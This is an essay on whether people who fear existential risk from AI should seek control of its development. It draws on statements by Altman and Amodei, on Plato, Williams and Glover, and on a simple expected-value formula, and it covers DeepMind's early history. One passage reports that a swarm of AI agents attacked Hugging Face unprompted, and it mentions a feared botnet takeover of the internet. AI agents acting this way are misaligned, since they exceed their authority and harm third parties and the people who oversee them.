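# Should people who understand the existential risk from AI try to control its development themselves?

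## What it means to seek control of AI, and why the question arises

Some people who believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human civilisation, or damage it for good, conclude that they, or people who think as they do, should be in charge of building it. Others accept the danger but reject that conclusion. The disagreement concerns people who already hold a good deal of power. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed it, and all three men run companies that build the kind of system they warned about. The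 journalist Casey Newton recalled Altman's 2015 warning and the 2023 statement in *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, an April 2026 column in Platformer.

### The terms of the dispute

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it, so a person who gathers power to prevent one such catastrophe could in principle cause another.

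Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, however it works. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean much the same thing. Altman (2025) concedes that AGI is a loose term, but uses it for a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at a human level in many fields. Superintelligence is AI well beyond human level. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Worry about AI played some part in the founding of all three.

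The usual argument that it matters who leads in AI starts from the fact that AI can do AI research. Altman wrote in June 2025 that if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI says it believes internally that by March 2028 AI systems working alongside its staff may do a significant fraction of its research. A lab that reached this point a few months before its rivals might widen its lead, and could then turn that lead into economic and military advantage. Power won this way might also last. A dictator's rule can end when he dies or his officials desert him, but an owner can copy software indefinitely, and the software will not refuse an order unless someone has built it to refuse.

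Every step in this argument is uncertain, especially the claim that a small lead will become a large one. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo quoted by Platformer that she had never seen the market so competitive, which suggests that no firm was pulling far ahead. But if the argument has even a fair chance of being right, leading a frontier lab seems an unusually important job.

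### Four meanings of control

"Control of AI" can mean at least four things, and people in the dispute slide between them. (Engineers have a further use of the word, for keeping a system from acting against its operators' wishes. That is a property of the machine and its safeguards. If it fails, no human being is in control in any sense.)

The most visible way to seek control of AI is to lead a lab. A chief executive sets research priorities, hires and fires people, and decides when a model is ready for release. A board, investors, courts and regulators can still block or limit these decisions.

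Having the final say within the lab is a different matter, because it belongs to whoever can settle a disagreement when the others will not give in. At OpenAI that turned out to be Altman, even though the board of its nonprofit parent had the legal authority to dismiss him, and he had said for years that it was important that it did. When the board dismissed him in November 2023, he led a revolt and threatened to rebuild the company inside Microsoft, according to *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI Cutting Corners on Safety*, a hostile account. He was back within days. The co-founders had quarrelled over the final say years earlier. In Infobae's *Sam Altman pide democratizar la IA* (2026), Altman recalls how firmly he refused Elon Musk the unilateral control that Musk wanted over OpenAI, though he gave this account on the eve of a trial against Musk.

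Commanding the finished system means deciding what a very powerful AI does, on whose instructions and against whom. The stakes are much higher than in running a company. OpenAI's *Our principles* favours a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way over one in which a handful of companies use and control superintelligence. In October 2026, Altman described to his staff three proposals that the industry has discussed for developing AI safely. The headline of The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* highlights an extreme one, in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that rivals would need to train their own systems.

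Finally, someone might set the rules for all developers, as a legislature can do without owning any chips. In a 2023 television interview, recounted in The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*, Rebecca Jarvis of ABC asked Altman who should put guardrails on ChatGPT, and he answered that society should. He imagined representatives of the major governments and of trusted international institutions writing a document on what AI systems may do and must never do, which developers would then follow. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI has since gone further, favouring an organisation through which the world could act together and slow frontier development when necessary.

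Each of these positions can lead to another. Whoever has the final say in the leading lab when a decisive system is ready will be the first to command it, and may then be able to dictate rules to everyone else. Rule-makers who act early enough can prevent both outcomes. The dispute is about control of AI development, meaning the final say over whether, how fast and for whose ends anyone builds advanced AI. A chief executive with complete authority over a lab three years behind the leader has very little of this power.

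Influence is weaker than control. Safety researchers, outside auditors, journalists, advisers to ministers and voters can all change what a lab does, sometimes a great deal, but someone else can overrule them. OpenAI once promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the safety of superintelligence. *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI Cutting Corners on Safety* reports that the company never delivered the computing power and later dissolved the team. The researchers had enough influence to obtain the promise but no way to enforce it.

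### Altman and the ring of power

The best-known recent statement against seeking control comes from a post by Sam Altman, whom many would name as an example of someone seeking it. He wrote the post after a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at his house in San Francisco on Friday 10 April 2026 and then threatened OpenAI's headquarters. The device bounced off the house and hurt no one, according to the post, which PC Gamer covers in *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. The suspect had recently written that he feared AI would lead to human extinction, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report cited in Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026).

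Altman responded on his personal blog. He called the public's fear of AI justified, admitted to many mistakes, and offered an explanation for the feuds among the people who run his industry. "Once you see AGI you can't unsee it," he wrote, and he compared the effect to the ring of power in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. In the novel, the Ring gives its bearer power over others and corrupts whoever uses it, well-meaning or not. The wizard Gandalf refuses to take it because he knows he would want to do good with it. Altman said that the ring in his comparison was the totalizing philosophy of "being the one to control AGI", not AGI itself, and he thought this philosophy made people do crazy things.

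Sam Altman's remedy was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring", as quoted in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction*. He thought the two obvious ways to do this were to put AI in the hands of individuals and to make sure the democratic system stays in control, even where it is messy and slow. He said OpenAI wanted a voice and a stake without having all the power.

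Critics answered that Altman himself holds the position he warns about. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that Altman was in effect agreeing with his severest critics, who also think he should not be free to develop superintelligence on his own authority. Yet when lawmakers propose binding rules, Mowshowitz added, Altman tries to avoid any meaningful democratic control. Newton reported in Platformer that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for frontier labs, and had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It had also sent a sheriff to serve a subpoena on a nonprofit that advocated for a later California bill. Most recently, it had backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harms caused by its models, as long as it had not caused them recklessly or intentionally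 and had published safety reports. Newton acknowledged that this was, to some extent, working within the democratic process. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief competitor, but his case rests on named bills and a subpoena, which readers can check.

The objection weakens the reassurance, but it does not show that Altman is wrong about the ring. A man can hold a dangerous office and be right about the danger, and he may even know more about it than outsiders do. Altman can consistently lead a lab while rejecting sole command of the finished system, but only if at some point he gives up command or somebody takes it from him. His plan leaves that point vague. In *The Gentle Singularity*, his essay of June 2025, Altman proposed first solving the problem of making AI systems do what people really want, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not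 too concentrated in any person, company or country. Between those two steps, somebody has superintelligence and has not yet shared it. He does not say in the essay who that would be, or what would oblige them to share it.

Mowshowitz also objected to the remedy itself. If everyone has their own superintelligence, he argued, anyone who controls theirs closely will fall behind those who let theirs act freely, so people will gradually hand over every decision that matters. He concluded that a good outcome needs an arrangement other than a single holder or a free-for-all, and that nobody yet knows what it is. The argument assumes that no law restrains the competition (he limits it to sharing in its "default form"), and a defender of Altman could reply that democratic control, the second half of the remedy, is meant to supply that restraint. That reply again raises the question of OpenAI's record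 on legislation.

Most of the industry has by now been accused of wanting the ring. Musk accused Altman of it before Altman wrote about it. At the TED conference in April 2025, the interviewer Chris Anderson repeated the charge to Altman on stage, under a picture of the Ring, and noted that it might fit Musk just as well. Altman demanded examples, and *OpenAI 13* lists eight in response. He conceded that he had changed over the years but said that the change had been gradual and that he did not feel any different. One would expect that answer whether or not power had slowly corrupted him. In the April 2026 memo, Dresser told OpenAI's staff that Anthropic's story rests on the idea that a small elite should control AI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called that a caricature.

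In August, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) again reported Altman's worry about concentrated control. In September Altman named two ways AI could go very badly: humanity could lose control of the future to AI, or too much power could end up in one place. *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (Infobae, 2026) notes that his examples included a country and a lab. The same week, Amodei said on CBS that it had always been strange for a private company to build this technology, and that he would accept some form of joint governance by democratic governments. The heads of two frontier labs are therefore still building AI while saying publicly that nobody in their position should have sole control of it.

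### An old question

Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, contains early versions of both sides of the dispute. In Book I (347c) Socrates considers why a decent person would agree to govern. Neither money nor honour attracts such people, he says, so they must be compelled, and the heaviest penalty for refusing is to be ruled by someone worse. Good people take office because they fear this penalty. They see governing as a necessity, because they can find nobody better than themselves, or even as good, to do it instead.

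In Book VII of the *Republic* (520d), Plato describes an ideal city whose philosophers would much rather keep studying than govern. He says that a city has the best government, and the least civil strife, when its future rulers are the people least eager to rule, and that eager rulers produce the opposite. A few lines later he explains that where people regard office as a prize, they fight over it, and the fight ruins both them and the city.

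The passages are consistent, since a person can accept an office without being eager for it, but they suggest different answers about AI. A researcher who starts a lab because careless people would otherwise develop AI first is reasoning as in Book I. Altman's remark about the ring is closer to Book VII. Plato's philosophers also have a justification that the founder of a lab cannot easily claim, because the city educates them for the task and then makes them take their turn. Book I excuses a good person for accepting power, but saying that the same person should seek it goes further. The excuse also depends on a comparison with the alternative controller, meaning whoever would be in charge if that person stood aside, and in Plato's version the person making the comparison is one of the two people compared.

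### Prediction and recommendation

Altman's remark about the ring is a prediction that people who grasp what AGI would mean will tend to want to control it. It is easy to confuse this prediction with the claim that they should seek control, because the size of the stakes seems both to explain the wish and to justify it.

Altman's word is some evidence for the prediction, because he has watched these people closely for a decade. But he has mostly watched people who run AI companies or have fought over them, and that group will include few who saw the same danger and chose to write, campaign or work in government instead. Mowshowitz, for example, who thinks it likely that everyone will die, runs a blog. *OpenAI 13* reports that several of the senior people at OpenAI who worried most about existential risk resigned after concluding that they could do little from the inside. The prediction may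 describe a tendency, but it isn't true of everyone who understands the risk.

Even a well-confirmed prediction that people who understand the risk will want control of AI would not support the recommendation that they seek it, and might count against it. If the prediction is true, many people will want control at once, and each of them has a reason to distrust their own judgement that they are the right person for the job. The recommendation could be sound even if the prediction were false. Plato, for example, argues that decent citizens ought to take office even though they do not want it. The recommendation needs premises of its own, beginning with the claim that somebody will build transformative AI whatever the people who fear it decide to do.

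## The argument for taking charge, premise by premise

At its strongest, and in the words of someone deciding whether to start or lead a frontier lab, the argument for taking charge goes like this:

1. The stakes are extreme. Advanced AI could kill everyone or ruin humanity's prospects for good.
2. Somebody will build it whether or not I take part.
3. Whoever leads will have unusual influence on how it turns out.
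4. I would handle that position better than the alternative controller would.
5. I have a real chance of leading.

So I should try.

Altman's 2015 email to Musk, which proposed that someone other than Google should build advanced AI first, roughly follows this outline, and so does Anthropic's founding rationale. The fullest recent version is in Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He recalls wondering, years before he founded Anthropic, whether to work on AI at all. People around him saw the technology as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, but he came to think the risk depended on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. A company that chose well could therefore make the total risk lower than if the company did not exist.

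The right comparison is between the world with the lab and the world if nobody had founded it, because a lab can be far more careful than its rivals and still make the world worse off.

### Why the danger alone is a reason to stop

The warnings from inside the industry are severe. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that Anthropic researchers claimed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Days later, in September 2026, their chief executive published his own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). A swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

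These are judgements, and nobody has measured the risk. In January, Amodei (2026) himself acknowledged in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might advance much more slowly than he imagined and that some of the dangers might never appear. But the argument for taking charge does not depend on certainty. About eight billion people are alive, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. To refute the claim about stakes, a critic would have to show that the risk is negligible, which is much harder than showing that it is uncertain.

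High stakes also magnify the harm from mistakes, however. A founder who raises the risk by one percentage point does as much harm as one who lowers it by a point does good. High stakes make it more important to know whether entering helps, but they aren't evidence either way.

The danger by itself is a reason to close the labs. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published in the week of the Center for AI Safety's statement, argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. The post suggested that most signatories probably thought runaway AI was still a long way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. That was a charitable explanation for why they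 kept working, but it no longer fits a chief executive who is talking about the next six to twelve months. He needs another reason to keep his lab open, and the usual one is that the other labs would carry on if his closed.

### Whether somebody will build it anyway

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that nobody can stop AI. He says the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that authoritarian countries would keep developing it even if every company in the democracies stopped.

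Events in the autumn of 2026 gave him some support. Donald Trump refused his proposal to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI. Alberto guessed that the slowdown would not happen. In October Altman told his staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for everyone to agree, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), which draws on The Information's report of the meeting. Huxiu's writer saw this as a trap in which each company must keep racing towards superintelligence now to be the one that develops it safely later, so none will slow down first.

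All this is good evidence that nobody has agreed to stop. It is weaker evidence that nobody could. Dave Karpf, who has spent years dissecting the manifestos of technology executives, denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. New technologies follow the money, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues, and regulation changes where the money is. There is a physical bottleneck too. *Architects of Our Own Demise*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that only the United States, with its allies, and China have the supply chain for the most powerful chips, so that agreement between two governments might be enough. (The author later added a note saying that he or she had significantly changed position, without yet saying how.)

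Even if somebody will eventually build a dangerous AI system, a partial restriction could delay it. Suppose better algorithms triple the effective computing power behind the best systems each year, and more and better chips multiply it by another four or five, roughly in line with estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Together they multiply it by about 13 a year. If governments froze the hardware and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, what is now a year's progress would take nearly two and a half years, and a dangerous system five years away would be about twelve years away. Progress in algorithms might also slow without new hardware, or a secret project might cheat, so the calculation only illustrates how a freeze could cause a delay and doesn't predict its length.

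The founder needs something close to the stronger claim. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make them safe. By his own reasoning, a founder who brings those levels forward by a year has done real damage, even if someone else would eventually have reached them.

In November Amodei still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. The benefits and the hope of safety are reasons to want AI, and they would remain even if every government offered to sign a ban. Someone can consistently believe that AI is both unstoppable and worth building, but then they are not building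 it only because others would. The argument that others would build it anyway might persuade a reluctant builder, but it may be only a convenient justification for someone who already wants to build it.

### How much the leader decides

The claim that AI is coming regardless is in tension with the claim that whoever leads its development can change the outcome. If commercial and military pressure settled everything, it would hardly matter who ran the leading lab. Amodei's answer is that nobody can prevent AI, but its builders decide how carefully they train a model, how well they can inspect it, what safeguards they put on it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

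How much a lead matters depends on how the contest ends. Huxiu reports nicknames for two of the three endgames that Altman described in October. The "Demis plan", after Hassabis, would merge the major labs. In the "Eliezer plan", named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, a single firm shuts down its rivals. Altman told his staff that he opposed this and preferred an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would leave companies free to do research but inspect and restrict them once their models passed certain thresholds. A lead matters most if one firm shuts down the others, which is the outcome Altman rejects. Someone who expects a regulator has less reason to want to be first and more reason to care who writes its rules.

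*AI centralization and the One Ring*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also compares a single successful AGI project to Tolkien's Ring. The post is deliberately one-sided, but it acknowledges that one project might still be the best option available, because it may be harder for many developers to coordinate on high safety standards.

Winning might also not be enough for the leader. *Architects of Our Own Demise* argues that even if the technical problem is solved, and smarter-than-human systems neither deceive nor disobey their owners, humans may still lose out in a world with as much conflict as ours, because the machines would outcompete them in economic, military and political struggles. A commenter on the post describes how this might happen without malice, because every company and every army has to hand its work to AI agents or lose to one that does. If that is right, a careful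 leader and a careless one would bring about nearly the same outcome unless somebody restrains this competition.

Leading labs also don't get everything they ask for. Alberto thinks that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them. Yet when Amodei asked for a slowdown, with public support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis, the president refused. "Technology is power but not more so than power itself," Alberto concluded. But according to Amodei, a White House accord later advocated steps similar to his proposal that outside evaluators work inside each lab with employee-like access.

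He describes Anthropic changing the industry by more modest means than seizing power. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, and says it works best for the leading company but also works to some extent for others. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked how large the effect is.

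### Better than whom?

Whether "I would handle it better" is true depends on who would control AI otherwise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This may be a fair description of what would happen if every company in the democracies gave up, but not if Anthropic alone did. If Alberto is right that OpenAI is the other leader and that China is far behind, Anthropic's departure would put Sam Altman ahead, not Xi Jinping. Another lab is a much less frightening alternative than a dictatorship, and a lab's founder has to show that she would do better than that lab.

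Knowledge of the danger gives the claim some support, since people are unlikely to guard against a hazard they have never heard of. Sacrifices are better evidence, and Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. But the others who might control AI also know about the danger. Altman and Hassabis signed the same statement on extinction that Amodei did. Any advantage one of them has over the others must therefore lie in his judgement, his character or the constraints on his company, and each of these is harder for him to assess in his own case than his knowledge is.

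Karpf is unimpressed by good intentions. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and expects to tell investors about a $30 trillion market. He advises taking Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

A more general objection is that who is in charge matters less than it appears to. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post written after a conversation with Altman about AGI, credits the United States' survival over 250 years to its checks and balances, since not all its presidents have been saints or geniuses. It also warns that centralised means may never lead to a decentralised future, just as bloody revolutions often end in authoritarian rule. A founder can answer that she will accept checks, but then part of the improvement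 she promises comes from those checks, which would also improve her rival's conduct.

### A test with four numbers

A simple formula can combine these claims. All the numbers in the illustration below are invented.

Let *q* be the chance that the founder gains control if she tries. Let *p_m* be the chance of a good outcome with her in control (*m* for "me"), and *p_o* the chance of a good outcome under the alternative controller. Let *r* be the risk that her entry adds, whoever wins, for instance by speeding everyone up. If she stays out, the chance of a good outcome is *p_o*. If she enters, it is

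*q* × *p_m* + (1 − *q*) × *p_o* − *r*.

Subtract *p_o*, and what remains is *q*(*p_m* − *p_o*) − *r*. Her entry helps only if

***q*(*p_m* − *p_o*) > *r*.**

Suppose she has a one in five chance of winning, so *q* = 0.2, and that *p_m* = 0.8 and *p_o* = 0.7. Before subtracting *r*, she improves the world's chances by 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percentage points, which is an enormous good when extinction is at stake. But if she has overrated herself a little and her true *p_m* is 0.72, the gain falls to 0.4 points. An error of only 8 points about her own competence has led her to overestimate her usefulness by a factor of five. If her entry also adds one point of risk, she would help by 1 point if her estimate of herself were right, but she actually does harm, by 0.6 points.

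Dividing *r* by *q* gives the advantage she needs over the alternative just to break even. For *r* = 0.01:

| Chance of gaining control (*q*) | Advantage needed to break even (*p_m* − *p_o*) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points |
| 20% | 5 points |
| 5% | 20 points |
| 1% | 100 points |

This is why a real chance of leading belongs among the premises. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI plainly have one. For almost anybody else who founds a lab now, *q* is tiny, and the last row shows that their leading would have to make the difference between certain doom and certain success. A very small lab would presumably also add less risk, so the table overstates the case against it. But things that would make it a contender, such as money, talent and speed, are likely to raise *r* as well as *q*. Amodei admits that his own company faces the same tension, because being ahead gives it more power to raise other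 labs' standards but "also accelerates the field".

The single number *p_o* also leaves out which rival the founder would displace. Imagine two rivals, equally likely to win, one careless (a 0.5 chance of a good outcome) and one careful (0.9). The average is 0.7, as before. If the founder, at 0.8, wins only where the careless rival would have won, her entry raises the chance of a good outcome by 6 percentage points. If she hires the careful rival's researchers and wins over its investors, so that she wins only where it would have won, her entry lowers that chance by 2 points. A new lab that advertises its concern for safety will probably recruit people who care about safety, many of whom would otherwise have worked at the more careful existing labs.

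The formula leaves out the race to the top, which is meant to work even when Anthropic does not win. Let *s* be the amount by which the founder's example improves the chance of a good outcome under her rivals. That adds (1 − *q*) × *s* to her side. If *s* is one point, this adds 0.8 points, twice what the founder with a true *p_m* of 0.72 contributes by gaining control. So a defender of Anthropic can give up much of the claim to superior judgement and still have a case, but it is a case for influence rather than control. An auditor or legislator who can make the labs safer from outside also contributes *s*, without needing to win and probably with a much smaller *r*.

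Passing the test would not quite show that the founder should try, either, because the test only compares founding a lab with doing nothing. If she could add 0.5 points through other work, such as safety research or a job in government, that would be better than adding 0.4 points by founding a lab.

### The version for people who want to save themselves

The argument also has a selfish form, in which the founder wants control to protect herself and the things she values. She would rather own the most powerful system in the world than be at the mercy of whoever does. This reasoning is less straightforward for superintelligence than for most kinds of power. Someone who wins power usually at least gets to enjoy it, but a failed superintelligence might kill its owner along with everyone else.

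This changes the conclusion for someone who cares only about staying alive, because she would survive a careful rival's project but not her own careless one. Her interest is the same as everyone else's, and she should want AI to be developed by whoever is most likely to do it safely, even a competitor she detests.

Few people care only about survival. If a good outcome under someone else's control is worth 1 to the founder and death is worth 0, a good outcome under her own control is worth 1 + *b*, where *b* is the extra she gets from seeing her own values prevail or from not living under someone else's. Leaving *r* aside, control is worth having for her whenever *p_m*(1 + *b*) is greater than *p_o*. With *b* = 0.5 and *p_o* = 0.7, that is true as long as *p_m* is above about 0.47. She would accept a fall in humanity's chances from 70 per cent to 47 per cent, at the risk of her own life,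 and given her values this would not be a mistake. Fear of a rival's rule also raises *b*, so talk of dictators makes the selfish argument much stronger.

So the selfish version survives the objection that failure would kill the owner too, but it should worry others more than it reassures them. An owner's fear of death does guard against recklessness, but only until she would rather risk dying than see someone else win.

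Age and illness can also weaken the safeguard. A person who expects to die before a slower, safer AI arrives has little to lose from haste and might live to enjoy the benefits. Amodei writes that he feels the urgency personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later and he had an early cancer that medicine could not have treated fifty years ago. His story shows how strong the pull towards haste may be, though it isn't evidence that urgency has made him reckless, since he tells it at the start of an essay in favour of slowing down. *Architects of Our Own Demise* suggests directing AI at human ageing early, on the grounds that people who expected to live much longer would take their time over the rest.

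### George's job at the weapons laboratory

Philosophers were debating the argument that "someone worse will do it" long before AI labs existed. The best-known case is from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), his debate with Smart about the view that the right act is whichever brings about the most well-being.

The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* retells the story of George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such research. The older man replies that he is not keen on it either, but that George's refusal will not make the job or the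 laboratory go away. If George refuses, the job will go to a rival with no scruples, who will pursue the research more zealously. The question is whether George should take the job.

A utilitarian would say that George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive more slowly. Williams thought this answer came too easily. The utilitarian holds George as responsible for what the zealous rival would do as for what George does himself, which Williams called negative responsibility. (Yudkowsky's heroic responsibility, the idea that a person must see to it that a problem gets solved, is similar.) For Williams, people's lives consist partly of projects and commitments, and opposition to such weapons is one of George's. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, illustrates commitment with a father who looks after his own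 son, though other children may need the attention more, because he is committed to his son rather than to children in general. Williams argued that telling George he must drop his commitment as soon as dropping it would have better consequences is an attack on his integrity.

Utilitarians have tried to soften their answer by counting remoter effects. George might be miserable in the job, or his example might encourage other chemists to take such jobs. Williams doubted that these effects were large enough to rescue the theory, and he thought a committed utilitarian should regard the misery as irrational anyway. Other utilitarians defend the answer without softening it. Nikhil Venkatesh, in a doctoral thesis at University College London that defends utilitarianism, takes on three of Williams's objections, including the one about integrity. The simplest defence is that George's integrity begins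 to look like a luxury if keeping it means that the rival's weapons kill people. That defence is stronger when human extinction is at stake, and many people who side with Williams about George would hesitate to say that someone may let humanity die to preserve their own integrity.

But George's position is much better than a founder's. The job exists whether or not he takes it, so taking it adds no risk (*r* = 0), and he is certain to get it if he wants it (*q* = 1). He also does good by working slowly. The founder of a frontier lab creates a new competitor, may well lose, and cannot work slowly if she means to lead. So even if George should take the job, most of the case for founding a lab still has to be made. And if George is permitted to refuse even on such good terms, a favourable result from the formula does not show that the founder is obliged to go ahead.

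### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Two years after Williams, Jonathan Glover published "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), which begins with a very similar scientist. In the Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003), the man takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says that if he does not do it, someone else will. Glover grants this prediction by adding the word "rightly", and asks whether it excuses the man.

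Glover takes the consequentialist side, which holds that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) applies his question to another of Williams's characters, Jim, who can shoot one villager or watch a captain shoot that man and nineteen more. On a consequentialist view the substitute does matter, because if someone else really would do the same thing, equally well and at the same time, the scientist makes the world no worse by taking the job.

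This excuse is narrower than it sounds, because it covers only people who would be replaced by an exact equivalent, and few would be. When a talented researcher turns down a job, the employer gets the next-best candidate, or pays more, or waits. Even with an exact replacement, the excuse shows only that taking the job adds no harm. That is all Glover's scientist can claim, whereas George can claim to do some good, because his rival is worse. Founders of labs usually claim to do good, as George does, but their evidence (the others are racing, and nobody will stop) often shows only that they add no harm.

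Glover also warned against treating a small share of a harm as no harm at all. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and find a hundred villagers eating lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit steals one whole bowl, each has wronged somebody. If every bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers still go hungry, but each bandit can say that he made no perceptible difference to anyone, because no villager can notice the loss of one bean. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a lab that shortens the time available for safety work by a few weeks is responsible for its share of the harm, even if no one could detect the effect of those weeks alone.

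The excuse that someone else would do the job anyway can be true for each person who uses it but false for the group. Suppose that ten chemists are each willing to take the weapons job because one of the other nine would otherwise take it. Each of them is right about the other nine, but if all ten refused, the laboratory couldn't fill the post.

### Whether the belief makes itself true

Belief in inevitability can work the same way. Imagine ten labs, each of which would stop if it expected the other nine to stop. If they all believe that nobody will stop, they all carry on, and each sees the other nine confirm the belief. If they all believed that the others would stop, they would all stop, and that belief would also turn out true. An observer who sees only the first case cannot tell whether AI was unstoppable or the labs only believed it was.

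In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". A little earlier, he calls humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". He does not ask there whether this second belief might also be self-fulfilling, although some of the people who hold it decide how fast to build.

If even one capable developer would go ahead whatever the others did, then "somebody will build it" is a correct forecast regardless of what the others believe. The premise therefore depends on how many such developers there are and how capable they are. The American labs look more like the ten in the example. Altman's reason for not slowing down was that rivals would not, and he quickly promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also setting up a joint standards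 body, though according to Huxiu they still disagree about whether it should test models itself. The two governments are harder to judge. In September both rebuffed the proposal to slow down, but they have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds in a footnote. Neither has received a serious offer from the other to stop, so nobody knows how they would respond to one.

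The labs' own plans assume that much is still open to choice. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei's November proposals for legislation include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such limits protect people only if they bind every serious developer, including those in China. A ceiling on capability may be easier to agree on than a pause, because everyone keeps the benefits of AI below the ceiling. But enforcing either would require much the same system for finding large computing clusters, inspecting them and punishing violators. Anyone who thinks the world could enforce a ceiling therefore has little reason to call a pause impossible, though they may still think it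 unwise.

The founder's own decision is part of this process, because her lab becomes one more competitor that the others cite to explain why they cannot stop. The more careful her reputation, the more persuasive the example, since rivals can argue that they have no reason to hold back if even she thinks it is hopeless. Her estimate of *r* should include any rival who would have stopped but carries on because of her.

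## What followed when people worried about AI founded AI companies

Five companies have set out to build advanced AI after their founders warned that it might be catastrophic: DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Each group of founders worried about what someone else would do with the technology, and from OpenAI onwards that person was often the head of an earlier company on the list. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which came to trial in 2026, has made much of the founders' private correspondence public.

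### DeepMind and its buyer

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg in particular feared what they were trying to build, and in a 2011 interview on LessWrong he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. *DeepMind and Google*, a long article on the struggle between the two companies, reports that DeepMind's main early backer, the investor Peter Thiel, supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million it raised. Thiel, by contrast, had said in 2009 that he feared a robot uprising less than a long wait for the Singularity, the moment when machines start to improve themselves faster than people can follow.

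Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, and DeepMind was to have an ethics board. The Guardian asked both companies several times for information about the board and got one answer on the record. In January 2016 Hassabis said DeepMind had convened the board, which was "progressing very well" but was internal and discussed confidential matters. DeepMind would not publicly confirm that the board had ever officially met, let alone refused anything.

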